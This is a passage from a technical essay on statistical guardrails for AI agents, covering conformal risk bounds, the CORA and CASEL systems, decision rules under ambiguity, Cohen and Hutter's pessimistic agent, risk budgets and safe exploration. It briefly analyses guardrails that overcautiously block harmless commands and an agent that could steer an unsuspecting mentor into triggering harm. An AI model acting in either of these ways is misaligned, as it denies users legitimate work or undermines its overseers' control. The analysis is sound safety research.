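A more direct approach is to look only at the labelled actions that a cut-off accepts and calculate an upper bound on their harm rate. If the bound is at most C, the designers can use the cut-off. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) turns this into an algorithm that searches for the cut-off by repeated halving. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) states the resulting theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the selective risk of the chosen cut-off is at most C. Unlike the average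 guarantee, this one limits how often the designers would end up with a bad cut-off.

The choice of bound makes a large difference. Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality, which for n accepted actions gives

harm rate ≤ observed rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For 1,000 accepted actions with no harm and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 3.9% on the harm rate, while the exact binomial bound is 0.3%. Hoeffding's inequality allows for outcomes that vary as widely as possible between 0 and 1, so its margin is the same whether the observed rate is 0% or 50%. Its bound is loose for rare harms because they vary much less than that. But it also works for graded losses, such as the fraction of a user's files that a command destroyed.

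| Accepted actions, none harmful | Exact bound, one cut-off | Exact bound, 20 cut-offs | Hoeffding, one cut-off | Hoeffding, 20 cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

To get below a 1% limit with Hoeffding's inequality, the designers need about 15,000 accepted actions without harm, 50 times as many as the exact bound requires. Blocked actions don't count towards this total, even if they are labelled, so a very strict cut-off leaves little evidence about the actions it accepts. With only 50 accepted cases, Hoeffding's margin is 17 percentage points. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) concentrates its evaluation on moderate acceptance rates for this reason.

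The columns for 20 cut-offs include a correction because designers who try several cut-offs and keep the loosest that passes need all the bounds to hold at once, as with the score groups. *Learn then Test* (2021) tries to reject, for each cut-off, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit. The designers calculate a p-value for each hypothesis, which is an upper bound on the chance of seeing so little harm if the hypothesis were true. The simplest correction is to reject a hypothesis only if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of cut-offs.

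*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives the p-value that follows from Hoeffding's inequality. When the observed rate is below the limit, it is

exp(−2n(C − observed rate)²).

If all 1,000 labelled actions are harmless and the limit on the harm rate is 1%, Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of 0.82, which is almost no evidence that the harm rate is below the limit. The exact binomial p-value is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

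Instead of dividing δ, the designers can fix the order of the cut-offs in advance, from strict to loose, test each one at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. They can accept a cut-off that is too loose only if the first such cut-off in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

In the set of 3,000 commands, the low group passes by itself. The low and middle groups together also pass, with 15 harms in 2,500 commands and a bound of 0.92%, although the middle group would fail by itself. All three groups together fail, with an observed rate of 2.5%. If the designers instead divide δ among the three cut-offs, the bound for the low and middle groups rises to 1.02%, so they fail and the guardrail blocks 1,500 more commands.

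Sometimes no cut-off meets the target. For their image-restoration model, Zhang and colleagues looked for cut-offs on the predicted harm probability at which the exact 95% bound was at most 25%. They repeated the search in five calibration sets of 215 to 229 actions. Four sets gave cut-offs between 0.46 and 0.66. The fifth gave none, because even the actions that the model rated safest did harm too often to meet this lenient target. A designer with only that set would have had to block every action. Zhang and colleagues treat the cut-offs as a diagnostic, not a safety guarantee, and none of their agents used them.

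### Agents that operate phones

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that tap, type and swipe on a phone. A model called the Guardian scores each proposed action using the current screen and the user's original goal, which stays fixed so that text on the screen can't replace it. Actions that score below the cut-off run automatically. Another model, the Diagnostician, reviews the rest and recommends aborting, asking the user to confirm, or having the agent reconsider.

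Feng and colleagues' formula bounds the harm per proposal, because it counts blocked proposals in the total. It therefore doesn't support their claim that a 1% limit ensures that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful.

In a test with 1,075 proposed actions and a 5% limit, the system executed 90% of the proposals, and 2.4% of all proposals were both harmful and executed. That is 26 harmful actions among the 967 executed, or 2.7%. The two rates are close because the guardrail blocked only 10% of proposals. The best of five fixed cut-offs executed slightly fewer proposals (89%) and let less harm through (1.9%). Both results were well within 5%, but only the calibrated cut-off came with a stated limit.

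A second test also counted the blocked actions that ran after the Diagnostician's review. At the same cut-off, the harm rate rose to 5.67%, above the limit. If both tests used the same 1,075 actions, the review released 36 blocked actions, 35 of them harmful. Replacing the Diagnostician with simple rules raised the harm rate to 8.84%. The theorem covers only the actions that the cut-off lets through, so a fallback that can still run a blocked action needs its own bound.

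On the paper's benchmark of 150 harmful tasks, whether the guardrail helped depends on how harm is counted. The underlying agent, AutoGLM, executed harmful actions in 3.58% of all steps by itself and in 4.37% with CORA. As a share of executed steps, harmful actions fell from 6.42% to 5.34%, because the system executed many more steps with CORA. These figures need some caution, because for another agent the paper reports a lower harm rate per executed step than over all steps, which is impossible under its own definitions. The tasks also came from a different source than the calibration data, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

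### Agents that use tools over many steps

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the selective risk instead. Its system sits between an agent and its tools, and scores each tool call by multiplying the estimated probability of failure by the severity of the consequences, rated from 0 to 1. It then decides whether to run the call directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox or ask a person. A call may run directly only if its score is below a cut-off that satisfies Hoeffding's bound, corrected for the number of cut-offs tried.

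The calls within one task depend on each other, so the calibration uses only one randomly chosen call from each task. The bound covers the calls below the cut-off as a whole. If the system runs some of them directly and sends the rest elsewhere, the ones it runs may be worse than average. The paper therefore applies the bound to the calls that the complete system would run.

In a simulation with 40,000 calibration tasks, 20 cut-offs and δ = 10%, the calls that ran directly had an average loss of 0.48% of the maximum. The method could approve this policy only for limits of 1.5% or more, because Hoeffding's inequality added a margin of about 1 percentage point. At a limit of 1.4%, it chose a stricter cut-off, and below that it approved nothing. With 160,000 tasks, the lowest workable limit fell to 0.9%, and to 0.8% in 8 of 20 runs. The true loss never exceeded the limit, but Hoeffding's inequality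 is loose, and its margin took up most of the allowed loss. The formula that Gupta and colleagues use for binning accounts for the small variance of the losses and would give a bound of about 0.7% for the original policy with only 40,000 tasks.

The paper's main comparison measured how many 20-step tasks included a serious failure when every method had the same computing budget. It didn't use the certified cut-off. Ranking calls by the probability of failure alone led to serious failures in 14.75% of tasks, compared with 7.02% for CASEL. Ranking them by probability times severity did slightly better than CASEL, at 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of calls to a person, compared with CASEL's 8.7%. Adding an optional budget for the total risk of a task raised CASEL's failure rate to 11.82%. Once the risk budget ran out, the system directed its scrutiny to late calls that carried little risk.

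These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how well the interventions work. For example, it assumes that human approval prevents 96% of failures, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Halving the effectiveness of every intervention raised CASEL's failure rate to 21%.

### When only one outcome is visible

Whether an action did harm can depend on what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. Jin and Egami nevertheless bound the probability that a rule treats someone who would have done better without treatment.

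Their method, conformal policy learning, uses a randomised experiment and replaces the unknown harm label with one that errs on the side of caution. A treated person counts as possibly harmed if the outcome was bad. An untreated person counts as possibly harmed if the outcome was good, because treatment might have spoiled it. Anyone whom treatment would really harm gets this label in either group, along with many people whom it wouldn't. A new person receives the treatment if

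(1 + possibly harmed people who score at least as safe) / (1 + people in the calibration set) ≤ C.

This is the counting rule from conformal risk control, used with a cautious label. Jin and Egami prove that it keeps the harm rate within the limit at any sample size, even if the scoring model is wrong. The harm rate is again calculated over everyone considered, including the people the rule leaves untreated.

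The method chooses which half of the experiment to use for each type of person, to avoid counting too many people as possibly harmed. It uses treated people where bad outcomes under treatment seem rarer than good outcomes without it, and untreated people elsewhere. It can't be less cautious than this without further assumptions. In the earlier example from Richens and colleagues, the two treatments had identical outcome statistics but true harm rates of zero and 10%. The method has to allow for a harm rate of 20% in both cases, because 20% of treated patients died.

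Jin and Egami tried the method on an experiment in which a ChatGPT model talked to people about a conspiracy theory they believed. In the treatment group it argued against the theory, and in the control group it held a neutral conversation. The outcome was good if the person's belief score was below 50 afterwards. A person counted as harmed if their score would have been below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one.

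With a 2.5% limit, the rule selected 605 of 667 test participants for persuasion. The estimated harm rate was 2.47% across all participants, or 2.7% among those treated, compared with 3.92% if everyone were treated. These estimates should err on the high side. The rule gave up little of the benefit, since an estimated 25.4% of participants would end below 50, compared with 27.4% if all were treated and 10% if none were. But the 2.47% estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the test can't confirm that the true rate is below 2.5%.

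To use this method for the software agent, the designers would have to withhold some commands at random and record what happened to the data. Files rarely disappear by themselves within thirty days, so nearly every withheld command would count as possibly harmful, and the method would rely on the commands that ran. It would then attribute every loss after a command to that command, which the designers could do without an experiment. Random withholding would be more informative on a system where data often vanish for other reasons, such as a server with failing disks.

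## Choosing by the average estimate or by the upper bound

The guardrails so far have mostly blocked an action when an upper bound on its harm probability exceeded the risk limit. An agent that maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, needs only the average harm probability, not the upper bound.

### The case for the average

Suppose an agent gains 1 by running a command and loses 100 if the command causes harm. If the average harm probability is p, running the command is worth 1 − 100p on average. Refusing is worth zero, so the agent should run the command if p is below 1%.

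Suppose one command destroys data when it collides with another process, which happens at random 0.5% of the time. A second command is safe if the backup works but has a 10% chance of destroying data if it doesn't, and the engineers think the backup is 95% likely to work. Both commands have an average harm probability of 0.5%, so running either is worth 0.5. But if the plausible set includes the broken backup, the second command's upper bound is 10%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks it. Blocking a thousand commands like the second on separate systems would prevent about five losses but give up a net gain of 1,000 − 500 = 500.

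If all thousand commands relied on the same backup, there would be no losses 95% of the time and about 100 losses otherwise. People may consider 100 losses at once far worse than five losses on each of twenty occasions. But the designers can include that in the penalty for harm and still choose by the average.

A theorem proved by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 supports choosing by the average estimate. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that, according to the theorem, an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions of coherence chooses as though it gave every event a single probability and maximised expected utility. One of these conditions, the sure-thing principle, is that if two actions have the same outcome whenever some event occurs, that outcome should not affect the choice between them.

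On this view, the average already includes the worst world models in proportion to their weights, so a guardrail that also uses the upper bound counts them twice.

### Doubts about the average

The average depends on weights that may not be well known. Suppose a command has a 0.1% risk if there is a backup and a 90% risk if there is none. If the chance of no backup is 0.5%, the average risk is 0.55% and the agent should run the command. If the chance of no backup is 1.5%, the average risk is 1.45% and the agent should refuse. Few engineers could say which chance is right. The upper bound is 90% in both cases, as long as the plausible set includes the model in which there is no backup.

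In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg gave a reason for looking at the worst case: a person's best guess might change almost from hour to hour, while the worst expectation that still seems reasonable may be much more stable.

A defender of the average can answer that doubt about the weights is one more uncertainty to average over. If 0.5% and 1.5% are equally likely, the chance of no backup is 1% and the average risk is very close to 1%, so running and refusing are about equally good. A margin for the selection effect is also compatible with expected utility, because it corrects an average that would otherwise be too low. If the designers left a world model off the list, neither the bound nor the average accounts for it.

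### Waiting for information

Harm is often irreversible, but an agent that refuses to run a command today can usually still run it tomorrow, after someone has looked at the backup log.

Deleting the directory in the earlier example had an average risk of 1.6%, so running the command at once is worth about −0.6 and refusing is worth zero. If the agent reads the log first, it can run the command only when the backup works. The backup works 95% of the time, and the risk is then 0.1%, so this plan is worth 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

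The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers expected utility. The proof compares two ways of choosing. Let f(j, k) be the value of action j if the observation gives result k, multiplied by the probability of that result. An agent that looks first can choose the best action for each result, while an agent that doesn't look must use one action for all of them. Therefore

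sum over k of [max over j of f(j, k)] ≥ max over j of [sum over k of f(j, k)].

The two sides are equal only if a single action is best whatever the result. Torsell notes that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and that Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

Good's theorem weakens the claim that an agent should treat two commands the same way when their average estimates are equal. No inspection would help with the command that has random collisions, and the agent should run it. With the uncertain backup, checking first raises the value from 0.5 to 0.95. The width of the interval matters here because it shows that the agent may have something to learn.

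Environmental economists reached a similar conclusion about clearing forests. Because a cleared forest can't be restored, preserving a forest for now lets people decide later, when they know more about its value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses its title as the name for this gain from waiting and credits the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. Comparing averages without including the option of waiting makes clearing look too attractive. But the corrected comparison still uses expected values, so irreversibility is a reason to check first rather than to use the upper bound. Waiting can also do damage, as in the OECD's example of global warming, which continues while governments wait for better science.

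### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg challenged the sure-thing principle. In one of his examples, one urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and a second urn holds exactly 50 of each. A person wins $100 for drawing a chosen colour. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the second urn for either colour. No probabilities fit these choices, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely in the first urn.

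In another example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People compare a bet on red with a bet on black, and then a bet on "red or yellow" with one on "black or yellow".

| Winning colours | Lowest possible chance | Best estimate | Ellsberg's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Black | 0% | 33% | 8% |
| Red or yellow | 33% | 67% | 42% |
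| Black or yellow | 67% | 67% | 67% |

People often prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". In each comparison, both bets have the same outcome if the ball is yellow, so by the sure-thing principle anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

Ellsberg collected these answers informally, and some economists, including Paul Samuelson, followed Savage's conditions. But many people who broke the conditions stood by their choices after thinking them over, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him. This is evidence that thoughtful people knowingly reject the principle, but it doesn't prove them right. Ellsberg argued only that it was too early to call them irrational.

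The last column of the table shows a rule he proposed to describe such choices:

ρ × best estimate + (1 − ρ) × worst reasonable estimate,

where ρ is the person's confidence in the best estimate. The table uses ρ = 25%. A guardrail could apply the same mixture to the average harm probability and the upper bound. A command with an average of 0.5% and a bound of 10% would then meet a 1% limit only if ρ were at least 95%.

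### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, gave worst-case reasoning a foundation like Savage's. Their agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one. It works out an action's expected utility under each distribution, takes the lowest, and chooses the action for which this lowest value is highest. They prove that an agent's preferences have this form exactly when they meet five conditions:

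- The agent can compare any two actions, and its preferences never run in a circle.
- If it prefers one action to another, it still does after mixing both, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.
- An action that is at least as good in every possible situation is at least as good overall.
- If two actions are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.

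A sixth condition, that the agent is not indifferent between all actions, makes the set of distributions unique.

The second condition is the main departure from standard expected utility. The standard version applies when both actions are mixed with any third action, not just a sure outcome. Gilboa and Schmeidler reject this because mixing can hedge. In the urn with unknown proportions, a person who tosses a coin to choose a colour has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so a cautious person may prefer the coin toss to a bet on either colour.

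With a benefit of 1 and a loss from harm of 100, the worst distribution for a command is the one with the highest harm probability, U, which makes running the command worth 1 − 100U. The agent should therefore run it if U is below 1%, which is the guardrail's rule. An agent with consistent preferences can thus follow this rule, at least for a single choice in which refusing is always worth zero.

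### Problems with the worst case

The designers still have to decide which world models to admit, and the theorem doesn't help with this because it derives the set from the agent's preferences. A model with a weight of 0.1% can change the average harm probability by at most about 0.1 percentage points, but admitting it can raise the upper bound from almost zero to 100%. A small change in the cut-off α can therefore reverse the guardrail's decisions.

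One admitted model that predicts disaster for every command is enough to stop the agent, and some models may predict harm even if the agent does nothing. One model might predict that patching a server will wipe it, and another that intruders will wipe it unless the agent patches it now. The worst-case probability of harm is then close to 100% for both options, which gives the agent hardly any reason to choose one over the other.

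A fixed limit doesn't account for the harm that refusing can cause. Suppose a command that copies files off a failing disk has an upper bound of 5% on its probability of harm, but there is at least a 20% chance that the disk will fail before anyone approves the command. A guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the copy and leaves the files in greater danger. Comparing the worst cases of both options would avoid this mistake. Ellsberg acknowledged that his rule favours familiar actions, sometimes even very risky ones, because people feel surer of the odds.

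Worst-case choices can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a ball is drawn from the urn with 30 red balls, and a person wins $100 if it is yellow or matches the colour they bet on, red or black. With no information about the ball, betting on black guarantees a 67% chance of winning, while betting on red guarantees only 33%. But if the person learns before betting that the ball is not yellow, the lowest chance of winning is 33% for red and zero for black, so red now looks better. Someone who expects to switch to red has a worst-case chance of 33%, and would pay up to about $33 not to be told whether the ball is yellow.

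In expected utility theory, Good's theorem rules out paying to avoid information. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem fails for agents with imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing decision rules. The result depends on how such agents handle a series of choices. In the urn example, a person who could commit to black in advance would lose nothing by hearing the news. For the software agent, a worst-case rule could be a reason not to read a log, even when reading it would use no resources.

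### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) combine worst-case choice with a way to avoid paralysis. They cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, and their agent considers only the more plausible world models. It adds models from the highest posterior weight down until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total, such as 95%. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected future reward that any of these models predicts, then follows the policy with the highest such value.

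Such an agent avoids novelty, so it learns little by itself. A mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, sometimes chooses an action for it. To decide when to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value of every policy is zero.

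Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and that the chance of deferring at any given step falls towards zero.

Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, for example the deletion of a customer database. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

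1 − (1 − β)/(c × w₀),

where w₀ is the prior weight of the true world model. The number c is the relative prior weight of an altered model, which agrees with the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

Until E happens, the two models fit the data equally well, so the altered model's weight stays at c times the true model's weight. By the martingale argument from the plausible set, the true model's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below w₀, so the agent keeps considering the altered model if β is close enough to 1. According to that model, any action that causes E is worth nothing, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it, because the list contains an altered model for every event of this kind.

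The required β can be very close to 1. With w₀ = 1% and c = 1/1,000, a 95% guarantee requires β = 99.99995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. But this can't raise c, because the true and altered models make the same predictions about everything that has happened so far. If the altered model takes 50 more bits to write than the true one, c is about 10⁻¹⁵, and β must be within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ of 1 even with w₀ at 1%.

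The altered models are the same kind of program that made the plausible set block harmless commands, so this agent is safe and overcautious for the same reason. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent would also avoid being the first to make a useful repair. The mentor can correct this by making the repair first.

With enough pessimism, the agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, but it can still behave differently from the mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns a reward of 1, and "tails", which earns one half. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. It therefore earns more than the mentor, but an observer is certain to become 99% sure that the choices are biased. The observer would be unlikely to become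 that sure if the mentor made all the choices.

The example also shows a gap in the safety theorem, which covers only events that the agent's own action triggers. The observer is certain to become convinced, but for β close to 1 the agent is unlikely to make the choice that convinces them, so the mentor usually makes it. Similarly, an agent might create a dangerous situation in which an unsuspecting mentor triggers the harmful event.

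The proofs assume that

- the lists of models include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy,
- the list of world models contains every model within some limit on computing time and memory, and a program within a related limit can recognise E,
- the true rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount, so that a prediction of zero reward is worse than anything that really happens.

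The designers can conclude that a catastrophe will probably never happen only if they also trust the mentor not to cause it. The performance results hold only in the limit, so the designers can't use them to predict how long the agent will take to match its mentor or how often it will ask for help. The agent also needs the exact posterior, and Cohen and Hutter report no experiments.

### Setting the risk limit and the error probability

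If b is the benefit of running a command, L is the cost of harm and r is the cost of refusing, running is better than refusing when b − L × p > −r. The risk limit is therefore

C = (b + r)/L.

With b = 1, L = 100 and r = 0, the limit is 1%. If r is 0.5 because someone has to do the job by hand after a refusal, the limit rises to 1.5%. If r is 0 and the loss from wiping a customer database is a million times the benefit of the command, the limit falls to one in a million.

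The right error probability δ depends on how far the true risk can exceed the bound when the bound fails. Suppose the designers test 1,000 commands from a group and use the exact binomial bound with δ = 5%. The group meets a 1% limit if at most 4 of those commands do harm. If the true risk is just above 1%, the group passes about 3% of the time, but running its commands is hardly worse than refusing them. If the true risk is 2%, it passes only about once in 70,000 such tests. For fair samples, 5% is a reasonable choice because large mistakes are much rarer than small ones.

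Bounds from a posterior need a smaller δ. A 95% credible bound of 0.2% leaves 5% of the posterior above it, where the harm probability could be as high as 100%. The average risk could then be about 5.2%, and running the command would be worth about −4.2. To be sure the average is below C, the designers need U + δ to be at most C, for example a bound of 0.5% with δ = 0.5%. The plausible set has a similar weakness. If the true model drops out of the set, nothing limits how far the bound can fall below the true risk.

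The choice of fallback can matter more than either number. The table gives the average value of four policies for three of the commands above, with a benefit of 1, a loss of 100 for harm and a limit of 1%. Asking a person reduces the value by 0.1. The inattentive reviewer refuses 14% of the commands that would do harm, about the same share as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and approves everything else. The careful reviewer checks whether the backup works before deciding.

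| Policy | Random collisions (average 0.5%, bound 0.5%) | Uncertain backup (average 0.5%, bound 10%) | Directory deletion (average 1.6%, bound 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Bound rule | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask an inattentive reviewer | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.47 |
| Ask a careful reviewer | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The average rule never does worse than the bound rule here, because the table is based on the assumption that the engineers' probabilities are correct. The careful reviewer does better than both rules for the two commands that depend on the backup, but wastes time on the random collisions, where there is nothing to find out. So a guardrail can use the bound to decide when to ask, provided that the reviewer will investigate. If the reviewer is inattentive, asking about the directory deletion is worse than refusing it outright.

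Cohen and Hutter also point out that people may approve a series of actions without recognising that it leads to disaster, even if they would never have chosen those actions themselves. This is a reason to ask the reviewer what the agent should do next instead of whether to approve its proposal.

If nobody can check the backup, the choice between the average and the bound depends on how much the designers trust their weights. Running the command with the uncertain backup is better than refusing as long as the chance of a broken backup is below 10%, which is twice the engineers' estimate. If the engineers' past estimates of this kind have often been too low by more than a factor of two, they would do better to follow the bound.

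## Staying away from dangerous states over many steps

Even if the risk of each command is limited, the risk of harm accumulates over a session. If every step carries a 10% risk, the probability of harm over 25 independent steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%, as in the exploding-bandit experiment. With the software agent's 1% limit, it is still 22%. Keeping the total below 1% requires limiting the risk of each of the 25 steps to about 0.04%.

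### Risk budgets

The steps need not share the risk equally. The chance that at least one of n steps causes harm is at most the sum of their separate risks,

P(harm in any step) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ,

whether or not the steps are independent. The designers can therefore give the agent a risk budget of 1% per session and subtract the harm probability of each command from it. If 20 of the 25 commands only read files and carry no risk, the other five can each carry 0.2%.

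The agent can decide what to do as it goes along, provided that it stops before the running total passes 1%. The chance of harm is at most the average final total across all the ways the session could go, and no final total exceeds 1%.

The agent doesn't know the true harm probabilities, so it has to subtract upper bounds on them from its risk budget. If all the bounds hold at once with probability 1 − δ, the risk of the session is at most the budget plus δ. With a budget of 1% and δ = 5%, the guarantee is only that the risk is at most 6%, so δ should be small compared with the budget.

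A risk budget that covers a long period allows very little risk at each step. If an agent runs a million commands a year and its yearly budget is a 1% chance of harm, it can allow each command a chance of only one in a hundred million. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 million harmless trials to show that a command is that safe. A budget can also run out partway through a task, when stopping may itself be dangerous.

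### Points of no return

Suppose the agent deletes the only backup of a database to make room for an upgrade, then starts the upgrade. No data has been lost yet, but finishing the upgrade now has a 5% chance of destroying the database, and aborting it has a 20% chance. If a guardrail with a 1% limit first intervenes at this point, it is too late, because both remaining options exceed the limit.

The guardrail needs to know the lowest risk that the agent can still achieve from each state. Call this m(s). It is 1 if s is already a harmful state, and otherwise

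m(s) = the minimum, over all actions, of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, action) × m(s′).

In the example, m is 5% once the upgrade has begun. It was zero before the deletion, when the agent could have stopped. Starting the upgrade without a backup therefore counts as a 5% risk, even though that step destroys nothing. A state is past the point of no return for a given limit if m(s) exceeds that limit.

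A computer can find m by value iteration. It starts with 1 for harmful states and 0 for all others, then applies the formula repeatedly. After k rounds, the result is the lowest achievable risk of harm over the next k steps. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that stopping early underestimates m, while a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. They therefore use variants of the algorithm that approach m from above.

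### How uncertainty creates distance

An agent that limits its risk will keep some distance from a hazard, even if nobody tells it how much. Suppose a robot moves along a line and falls off an edge at position 10. It lands near the point it aims for, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. This error exceeds 2.33 standard deviations in a given direction 1% of the time, so to keep its chance of falling to 1%, the robot can aim no further than 10 − 2.33 × 0.5, or about 8.8.

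Now suppose that its wheels may also be miscalibrated, so that every move is off by the same unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The two uncertainties combine:

furthest aim = 10 − 2.33 × √(0.5² + 1.0²) ≈ 7.4.

Each move that the robot makes and measures reduces the second uncertainty but not the first.

| Moves measured so far | Furthest aim, 1% limit per move | Furthest aim, 0.04% limit per move |
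|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| No limit | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The last column is for a robot that must make 25 moves with a total risk of at most 1%. The first measured move gives it about 1.5 more units of space, and the next nine together add about half a unit.

These figures average over the unknown miscalibration. A designer who prefers an upper bound could allow for the largest miscalibration plausible at the 95% level (1.64) and add the margin for noise. Under this approach, the robot would have to stay below 7.2 before any measurements.

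The robot can make its measurements far from the edge, where mistakes are harmless. But the measurements help only if its wheels behave the same way near the edge, which it can't check without going there.

### Exploring with Gaussian processes

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting without ever trying one that scores below a safety threshold h. It explores outwards from settings already known to be safe. One of the paper's applications was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in patients with spinal injuries, where a bad setting can cause pain.

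It models the unknown scores with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. After some measurements, the process gives a mean and a standard deviation for every setting. The standard deviation is small near settings that have been tried and large far away from them. Each round then has five steps:

1. For every setting, compute a lower and an upper bound on its score, a fixed number of standard deviations either side of the mean. If an earlier round gave a tighter bound, keep that one.
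2. Certify a new setting as safe if some certified setting nearby has a lower bound so high that the score can't fall below h on the way. The condition is lower bound − L × distance ≥ h, where L is the fastest rate at which the score can change.
3. Find the expanders, which are certified settings where a good result might allow new settings to be certified.
4. Find the potential maximisers, which are certified settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
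5. Try the expander or potential maximiser with the widest gap between its bounds, and record the score.

Suppose a patient rates comfort from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and comfort changes by at most 2 points per milliamp. At 3 milliamps, comfort lies between 7 and 8. The lower bound is 2 points above the threshold, so the algorithm certifies every setting up to 4 milliamps. If it then tries 4 and finds a lower bound of 6, it can certify settings up to 4.5.

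Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe, and that after a finite number of rounds its recommended setting is within a chosen margin of the best one it could safely reach. Halving the margin takes at least four times as many rounds. In one example, SafeOpt started with a single safe setting, and after 100 trials the region it had certified as safe was close to the largest it could reach.

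"Reachable" is an important qualification. If comfort drops below 5 between 5 and 6 milliamps but rises to 9 at 10 milliamps, SafeOpt will never try 10 milliamps, because every path to it from a certified setting crosses the dip. No other algorithm could certify it either, given the same assumptions and equally accurate measurements.

### When the smoothness assumptions are wrong

The theorem assumes that the designers start with at least one safe setting, that the measurement noise is bounded, and that the designers know the unknown curve's maximum slope L and a bound B on its overall complexity.

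If L is too low, SafeOpt can certify a harmful setting. Suppose the patient's true comfort is 7.5 at 3 milliamps and falls by 2 points per milliamp up to 3.5 milliamps, then by 6 points per milliamp. At 4 milliamps, which the algorithm has certified, comfort is only 3.5. If L is too high, the algorithm certifies few new settings. With L = 20, the same measurement certifies settings only up to 3.1 milliamps. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that a worst-case L is typically so large that it prevents expansion.

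The number of standard deviations in the first step causes a similar problem. Sui and colleagues set its square to

2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ),

where t is the round and γ measures how much the trials so far could reveal about the curve. With δ = 5% and γ = 1, the bounds lie at least 90 standard deviations from the mean in the first round. An engineer who wants to see any progress will be tempted to use two or three instead, but then the proof no longer applies.

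*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that some popular variants don't use L. One, from *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), certifies a setting whenever that setting's own lower bound exceeds the threshold. This avoids guessing L, but safety depends entirely on the Gaussian process being a good model of the curve.

Mistakes can also be permanent. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) presents an algorithm of the same family that keeps the rule that bounds may only tighten, so its safe set can never shrink. This does no harm if the bounds are valid, but if they are not, a harmful setting that has been certified as safe stays certified, whatever later measurements show.

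The method suits the software agent's numerical settings, such as how many records to migrate at once, but not its choice of command, since changing a single character can turn a harmless deletion into a disastrous one.

### A way back

SafeOpt also assumes that trying one setting doesn't affect which settings are available next. But a robot that drives down a steep ramp to take a measurement may be unable to drive back up. Even if every position on the ramp is safe, the robot can then no longer reach its charger or the places it still needs to explore.

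Sui and colleagues cite a 2012 method by Moldovan and Abbeel that allows only policies that can recover from any state they visit, and note that such a policy does not always exist. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) restricts exploration to states that the system can reach and return from without leaving the region certified as safe. A software agent could meet the same condition by saving a snapshot of the system and testing that it can restore the snapshot before trying anything new, in which case deleting the snapshot would count as an unsafe step.

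### Probabilistic shields

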